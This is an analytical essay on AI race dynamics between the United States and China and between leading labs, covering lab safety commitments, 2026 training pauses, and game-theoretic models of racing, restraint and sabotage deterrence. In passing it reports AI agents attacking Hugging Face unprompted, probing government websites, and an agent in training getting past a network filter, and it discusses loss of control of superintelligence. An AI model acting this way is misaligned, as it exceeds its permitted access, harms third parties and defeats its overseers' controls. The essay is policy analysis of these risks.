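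Parrack's case for the American lead rests partly on faster research and partly on the number of copies of a model a country can run, which also depends on compute. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each had to match China's research separately, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run far more copies for as long as its advantage in chips lasted.

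## What AI companies and governments do with beliefs about a lead

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a promise that depends on who is ahead. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival was about to succeed first. In 2026 Anthropic promised to delay its most advanced work if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the work is safe. Neither the United States nor China has made a comparable promise. The United States restricts China's access to chips but refuses to slow its own companies, while China calls for cooperation on safety and keeps trying to catch up.

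### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI worries that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

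This promise binds OpenAI when it is the follower. To act on it, OpenAI would have to conclude that a rival's lead will last until AGI arrives, and few companies are likely to conclude that in a field where the leader can change within weeks. The suggested trigger is also ambiguous. If OpenAI and a rival each had an independent, even chance of building AGI within two years, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, and each would have a 37.5 per cent chance of succeeding first. The rival's even chance would put it on the edge of the trigger, although OpenAI was just as likely to win. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival has the right values and takes enough care.

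In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (2026), a newer statement of the company's aims. It does not mention assisting a safer project, so Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would "no longer step aside". The new text acknowledges that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world, and promises openness about any changes to its principles. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with its clause on assisting such a project intact, so the commitment still exists on paper, though OpenAI gives it less prominence. The clause also survived the company's restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a comparison by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's earlier plans.

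### Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads

Anthropic's earlier safety policies committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February replaced this commitment with promises that partly depend on competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

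*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports another justification for the policy change. Under the old policy, Anthropic could face very burdensome measures or even a pause once a model reached a certain capability. This gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that capability, which could mislead outsiders about the risk.

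The table summarises the new commitments. The last row is a case for which Anthropic promises no delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
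| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and takes few precautions | No promise to delay |

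Under the July 2026 version, a model is "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is helping to compress two years of normal progress into one. Until then, the clause about leading does not require Anthropic to delay anything.

The clause also requires Anthropic to start waiting only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is near, but lets it stop as soon as it no longer believes in its lead. Anthropic does not define how many months make a lead significant. Clear evidence will probably be rare because companies often keep their best models to themselves, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It therefore promises least when a careless rival is close, which is the most dangerous situation in several models of races.

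Later versions kept the clause, but in April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic repeated this and wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the commitments do not cover. But competitors cannot rely on this freedom as they could on a promise. In the July version, Anthropic also made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count as the dramatic acceleration in the definition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

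In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the February policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily take the old policy as a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. If he is right, the February change gave up less than many people supposed, because the old promise was weaker than it sounded.

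### A lead as time to spend on safety

The safety policy concerns Anthropic's lead over other companies. In its May 2026 paper on 2028, Anthropic considered the American lead over China and described two possible outcomes:

- In the outcome it wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, so democracies have time to set rules for the technology.
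- In the other outcome, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts slightly weaker models to use more quickly in its economy and armed forces, sells cheap systems abroad, and shifts the balance of power in its favour.

The two outcomes differ mainly in what the American government does about smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. So Anthropic treats the lead as temporary unless the government acts, and expects people to look back on 2026 as the best opportunity to secure it. Neither outcome includes a joint slowdown. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about safety, but expects them to be most productive when the United States is far ahead.

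Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories close behind American ones would be careless about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In tests by the US government's CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence of weaker safeguards against misuse, but they are much less informative about how Chinese companies would handle a system that might escape human control.

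By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to use part of the lead to slow down. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. Two developments had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

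He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators can check safety practices, training methods and incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government support because they are legally difficult.
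3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If the lead is eight months and Chinese companies keep to their present pace, for example, American companies could stop completely for eight months or work at half speed for 16. Either way, they would be eight months behind their original schedule when China caught up.

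Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety research, but most estimates of the present American lead are shorter than that. To take that time and stay ahead, American companies would need either a larger lead or a Chinese slowdown. This explains why Amodei calls for both slowing down and keeping the lead over China as large as possible. The lead they need may be smaller than this suggests, however, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies advanced more slowly.

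### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported the September pause, and Common Dreams reported the November delay.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
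|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk simulated environments, and cyber tests by outsiders | Several weeks for the training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident of additional safeguards |
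| Late November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pauses came after it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Two reports give different reasons for the September pause, neither of which concerns the size of OpenAI's lead. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

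Rivals responded more to Amodei's proposal than to the pauses. The news agency ANI reported in September that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment to admit outside evaluators. His promise did not cover the speed of development. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

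Companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. But OpenAI shelved another release planned for October. Launch dates are a poor measure of restraint, because a company may have finished most of the training months earlier. Still, none of these responses involved a rival halting its own training because OpenAI or Anthropic had halted theirs.

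The pauses show that companies near the front can stop some work for weeks without a promise from their competitors. They are weaker evidence about longer delays, because most were short or covered only part of a company's work.

### How large would a lead have to be?

People in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

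Qian argues that when tests show Chinese models are behind, people anxious about China point to some other advantage that might soon let it overtake, such as its researchers, data or electricity. She finds these advantages much smaller than people suppose. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Chinese text is only about 1.1 per cent of the web, so Chinese and American companies train their models largely on the same material.

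Her main criticism does not depend on her factual replies, which do not rule out a sudden Chinese advance. If a government promises to slow down once its lead is large enough but never says how large, nobody can hold it to the promise, and it can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against restraint. Anthropic's safety policy has the same weakness because it does not define "significant lead".

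One reply is that no single figure would be right, because the necessary lead depends on how fast it could vanish. Suppose that American companies want to delay their work by three months. Their estimate of the lead might be two months too high, and China might gain another two months from a change in chip policy before they could react. They would then need a lead of seven months:

necessary lead = planned delay + possible error + possible sudden loss = 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

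With an eight-month lead, they could delay safely. If they might suddenly lose six months of that lead instead of two, they would need an 11-month lead to do so. These numbers are invented, but a government could answer Qian's question by substituting its own estimates and publishing them.

The reply is less convincing when the threat is theft, because theft can erase a 24-month lead as completely as an eight-month one. A government that fears theft has more reason to protect the weights of the best models than to postpone restraint until it is further ahead.

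### The charge of commercial self-interest

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. Arguments about the race with China are open to the charge of regulatory capture because companies can use them both to oppose rules that would slow them down and to demand restrictions on foreign competitors.

Several of the recommendations in Anthropic's May paper would help its business. It asked the government to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, to help American labs share information about them, and to promote exports of American AI. All three would make it harder for Chinese companies that sell cheaper models to compete. The Decoder called the paper's timing "no coincidence" in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, but a publication date cannot establish a motive.

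Amodei's proposal for coordinated pacing raises a similar suspicion, because he expects the leading developers to keep their commercial advantage under it. Competition law exists partly to stop leading firms from agreeing to hold back improvements, and smaller firms might find that such an agreement mainly protected the leaders. Government supervision and rules that apply only to the most capable models could each reduce this risk.

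A company that benefits from an argument may still be right. Fewer chips would slow Chinese laboratories no matter who recommended the restriction. But the company's interest is a reason to trust its claims about the Chinese threat less than tests by independent bodies, and to notice which of its recommendations have drawbacks for the company. Admitting outside evaluators brings Anthropic scrutiny as well as credit, while a ban on distillation would mainly benefit it.

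### The American government

President Trump has defended rapid AI development on economic and national grounds. In a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called the United States the world leader in "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that he did not want to do anything that could destroy AI's huge potential and opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain it. He accepted that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

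These reasons do not depend on how long the lead will last. Slowing down might lose a short lead, and it would postpone the economic benefits even if the lead were long. An official who accepts both arguments can oppose a slowdown whatever the measured gap, which is close to what Qian describes.

On 16 November, the American government announced that it would require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in foreign data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In the same week, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He seems to assume that it is acceptable for China to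 reach today's level as long as American companies have advanced further by then.

The Trump administration is divided over how hard to press China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about delays at the Commerce Department in restricting some Nvidia chips. Trump put off tougher limits before the summit and told reporters it would be unwise to insult China just before arriving there. Chip policy therefore depends on diplomacy and disputes between departments as well as on beliefs about the lead.

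### The Chinese government

Chinese policy documents treat the gap as one that effort can close. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the main world centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts.

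In these documents, foreign leads are temporary only if China works hard to end them. But the documents set goals without forecasting when China will succeed, and officials have reason to announce ambitious goals whatever they privately expect. Qian warns that foreigners often mistake such ambitions for achievements. The 2017 plan also predates today's language models and the American chip controls, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing judges the lead now.

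In public, Chinese leaders combine calls for cooperation with opposition to American restrictions. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had said it was strongly dissatisfied with the new chip rule and threatened countermeasures. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thinks that Beijing wants to preserve its relationship with Trump to stop further export controls. China could want to stop them whether or not it expects to catch up soon, because more chips would help it either way.

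### What the two governments discuss

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements were nearly identical except for the name of the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had accepted that term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

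Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but said the countries would keep competing for supremacy in AI.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his account, AI should also not be allowed to carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua's wording about human control was more general than this American account, and neither government had announced a way to check what the other's armed forces do.

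None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI, though an incident channel could reduce the harm after an accident and shared testing methods could make some accidents less likely. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contained a promise of more cooperation on AI but no announcement of a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved and that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

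## How far the models and the history apply to AI

American officials often compare AI with earlier races. The White House wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that the United States must win in AI just as it won the space race. Arbel and Tokson reject this comparison. How well an earlier race or a formal model applies to AI depends on the prize, the danger, the competitors and how much each competitor can see.

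### Is there a finish line?

The space race had a clear finish line, a landing on the Moon, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Arbel and Tokson expect a continuing contest over cost and reliability as well as ability. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that having the best model matters less than using AI widely, and that China may be years ahead in this. For example, China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and 18 fully automated port terminals. These figures are weak evidence of how widely China uses the newest AI, because ordinary industrial robots do not need it.

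Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a goal, which is why nobody speaks of a "GDP race". The only clear goal they see in AI is a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate the world. If AI cannot provide that, the loser may catch up later.

In patent-race models and *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner takes everything, so they apply to AI only if reaching some level of it gives the owner an advantage that large. Otherwise, models in which profits depend on the current gap between rivals, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are better guides. So is Britain's response to France's first ironclad, because Britain lost little by being second. The atomic bomb partly fits both cases. Its first test was a clear goal, but the rivals then competed over hydrogen bombs and missiles.

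### Could a lead of months become permanent?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes how a short lead might grow if AI systems took over AI research completely. If this made progress ten times as fast, a decade of work would take a year. A leader that reached this point six months before the follower would make five years' worth of ordinary progress in those six months. The follower would still be six months behind in time, but the gap in capability would be much larger. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading country's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely.

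The leader would still have to turn better software into power over a rival with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate hidden submarines or make missile defence so good that the rival could not retaliate. Arbel and Tokson reply that cyberattacks could not easily disable China's nuclear forces, because many of their systems are not on a network. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that armies need factories to build weapons in large numbers. They suspect an advantage would be decisive only if the gap were very wide, such as capability level 30 against level 15.

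The American atomic monopoly supports these doubts, because four years as the only nuclear power did not give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union. But the United States had few bombs at first and made them slowly, so the case is better evidence about gradual progress than about a sudden leap.

Powell's model of the commitment problem predicts war when power shifts far and fast, so it becomes more relevant if the leader in AI pulls ahead suddenly. In 1914 Germany feared that a follower would catch up, but in this case the follower would have the reason to attack early, because it would fear falling too far behind to recover.

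### Who would suffer from a disaster?

Models that assume one shared disaster cover only part of the risk from AI. They fit the case in which people lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone. Other harms would fall more unevenly. A cyberweapon that worked as intended would mainly hurt the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) warns that the few people in control of a superintelligence could also stage a coup in their own country. In that case, the winner's citizens would be among the first victims.

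When a danger threatens both sides, the leader has a reason to help the follower be careful. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This supports a narrow version of the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, in which a leader gives away safety methods but keeps its lead. Doing this in AI would be harder if a method that made models obey their owners also made them more useful.

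Many models also assume that both sides know how large the danger is. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that a competitor that does not believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever others do. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate that risk from known reactions. Nobody has a comparable method for calculating the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, so two governments could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence.

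### Companies, states and other competitors

The patent-race models and those of Fudenberg and Koh assume that each side wants profit, an assumption that fits companies better than governments. But a company's investors can lose only what they have put in, so the company might treat a disaster that ruined a whole country as no worse than bankruptcy, unless its managers also cared about the victims or feared for themselves.

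Investors may also abandon a company that falls behind, while a state that falls behind can still collect taxes. The British Admiralty could wait while France built the first ironclad, but an AI company that relies on new investment may find waiting harder. But companies cannot go to war to stop a rival from overtaking them, so the cases of 1914 and 1941 apply only to governments.

Companies in one country also share a government that can make all of them slow down. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic overall, but less so about such regulation than about agreements between countries. He sees regulation as a natural remedy because one of a government's basic jobs is to solve problems that private competitors cannot solve alone. Countries have no comparable authority above them, and he doubts that creating one would be wise. The models' pessimistic conclusions about rivals that cannot bind each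 other are therefore more convincing for the United States and China than for two American laboratories.

Most of the models have two players. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects lack the chips to compete at the frontier, but the number of developers still matters because the least cautious one can decide the outcome. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one will is about 10 per cent with two developers and 40 per cent with ten.

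As long as frontier AI models need scarce chips, treating the race as one between two countries may be a reasonable simplification. If better algorithms let many more groups build such models, the Non-Proliferation Treaty will be a better precedent than the two-sided contest over the hydrogen bomb, because the treaty needed the consent of many followers.

### Can a rival see a slowdown?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because a rival could monitor its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Data centres, like Soviet missile bases, do take a long time to build, and satellites can photograph them. Katzke and Futerman also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is less convincing, because the same data centre can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

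*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. This makes the Washington Naval Treaty a weak precedent for AI, because battleships were easy to count. The difficulty of measuring AI also gives more weight to Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing can collapse when rivals learn too late about each other's progress.

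An example from Katzke and Futerman helps show how good the monitoring would have to be. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent. If the United States thought its own risk was only 2 per cent, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 2 per cent. Confidence in one's own safety work makes an agreement harder to reach, because the agreement could allow less undetected cheating.

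### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in an influential 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four premises behind this kind of argument:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
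- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
- Another country is already racing, or is likely to.

If all four are true, even a very short lead could last long enough to decide the balance of power. Aschenbrenner also argued on safety grounds that a leader could use part of a comfortable lead for extra alignment work, which it could not do with a rival close behind. Some supporters of racing add that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, so slowing capabilities would slow safety research too.

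Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, objects that greater power does not guarantee control. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to achieve its political aims. These examples are good evidence that ruling a hostile population is difficult. They are weaker evidence on whether a leader could destroy a rival's weapons or laboratories. Doing so might be enough to keep the leader ahead.

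The fourth premise also lacks strong support. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. According to Mateusz, a journalist criticised the commission for citing no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, finds that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. A secret Chinese project might leave few public signs, but if the United States raced only because it suspected such a project, it could give China a reason to start one.

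Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety also requires the leader to slow down just when AI is improving fastest. The leader would have to believe its remaining lead was secure, but the argument for racing depends on the fear that a short lead could be decisive for either side.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous:

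1. A rival that expected to be at the leader's mercy would have reason to attack the project before its completion.
2. The advantage could be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to keep up. Such rapid progress would leave very little time to learn how to control it.
3. A technology that could overwhelm foreign armies would also let its controllers overwhelm democratic institutions at home.

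Better security could stop a rival from erasing the lead by stealing the leader's work, but the rival would then have more reason to use force.

However, fear may not lead to an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and that an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a rival who does not take superintelligence seriously will not race to build it, so the United States loses its main reason to hurry. But China might take it seriously and still prefer copying to war. A follower that expects to catch up within months has little reason to attack, so the risk of attack is greatest when the follower thinks the lead is about to become permanent.

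Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. The threshold is low because a lone winner gets only 2, hardly better than losing. Such a low payoff implies that winning would probably end in disaster, yet Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

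### Doubts about the size of the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept the premises of racing, then question how much the winner would gain. AI may improve gradually, and rivals may steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before its lead becomes decisive. They think these possibilities make racing less attractive even to a selfish state.

The paper's payoffs show that doubts about the prize are not enough to justify restraint. With the value of winning reduced, a country gets 3 if it races alone or if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The paper correctly concludes that racing is no longer better in every case, but a cautious government might still race as insurance.

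Their argument therefore depends on a country being able to influence its rival. They think that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that agreements or threats could discourage it from starting. This is plausible, but they do not measure how strongly governments respond to each other. The Soviet hydrogen bomb project was partly a reaction to reports of an American one, which suggests that programmes do influence each other. It is weaker evidence that American restraint alone would have stopped the Soviet project.

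### Deterring the leader with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to resist a bid for dominance, but they think the threat of resistance could prevent the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. States would threaten to disable a dangerous project, first by secretly damaging its training and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states warn clearly how they would escalate, be more open about their data centres and build them far from cities.

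For this to work, each state must see a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it and convince the other that it would. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats good visibility and the ability to sabotage as conditions for stability. But Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause partly because nobody could verify it. Both positions can be right only if spotting one large project is much easier than proving that no secret project exists.

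The precedents are not very close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. In each case, countries that were ahead in nuclear technology attacked a follower's programme. Deterrence in AI would require a follower to stop a leader, whose more capable systems might give it better cyber defences.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if those defences became good enough, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and a false report about a data centre could lead to nuclear war. They also note that attacks on data centres would not stop progress in algorithms, so deterrence would probably only delay AI development.

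### What restraint might cost

Carlsmith argues for restraint on the premise that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if researchers have more time to make AI safe. He therefore wants societies to develop the means to slow AI down before they are sure they will need them. Like Amodei, he notes that a leader that slows down alone can gain at most as much time as its lead, so a longer delay requires its rivals to hold back too.

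He takes the drawbacks of slowing down seriously. It could give ground to authoritarian governments, and an agreement strong enough to bind every country might concentrate power in whoever enforced it. A badly designed slowdown could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. If hardware and methods kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance abruptly when the restrictions ended. Delay would also postpone the benefits of safe AI.

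It is hard to decide when these costs outweigh the danger. Carlsmith accepts that restraint might sometimes be the worse choice even when a serious risk remains, but he offers no rule for recognising such a case. Governments might build the means to slow or stop AI development, as he wants, but wait for clearer evidence of danger until it was too late to use them.

In one of his examples, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 per cent, and the resulting world order is between the ones the two countries want. For each country, survival under its own preferred order counts as 1, survival under its rival's as v and extinction as 0. If the shared order is exactly halfway between the two, going slowly together is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, and rushing alone is worth 0.5.

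If v is above about 0.11, a country therefore does better by going slowly, as long as its rival does too. A country that considers its rival's rule as bad as extinction will rush even if it expects the rival to wait. So the argument about authoritarian governments affects how much risk a country will accept, as well as what it would lose by slowing down.

### Which races people remember

Historians have written far more about Pearl Harbor and Munich than about rivalries in which nothing happened. A leader that considered an attack and decided against it may leave only a few papers, and a follower that never started a programme may leave none. Suppose 100 countries face a closing window and ten go to war. If historians study all ten wars but only a fifth of the 90 peaceful cases, wars make up 36 per cent of the cases they study, although only 10 per cent of the windows led to war.

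Cases that ended safely can mislead too. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. The peaceful ending does not prove him wrong, since a one in three risk of war leaves a two in three chance of peace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the absence of nuclear war so far has encouraged governments to act as if deterrence will always work. The historical record also cannot include a race that ended in human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. The record may therefore exaggerate how often rivals go to war while giving too little weight to the worst disasters.

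### Numbers that nobody has measured

The models need figures for the risk of disaster, the value of winning and the effect of extra time on safety. Surveys of researchers are of limited help in estimating these. In 2023, 40 per cent of the AI researchers in a large survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A government cannot infer from this how likely such an AI would be to cause a disaster, or how much a year's delay would reduce the danger.

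The table changes only one number in Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction that remains if both countries go slowly.

| Extinction risk if both go slowly | Value of the rival's order above which a joint slowdown is better than rushing alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 45% | 0.82 |

A country that values its rival's order at 0.3 would go slowly in the first case if its rival did too, but would rush in the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to rely on the ranking of the payoffs instead of the exact numbers. That is sensible when the ranking is secure, but here changing one guess from 10 to 30 per cent reverses it.
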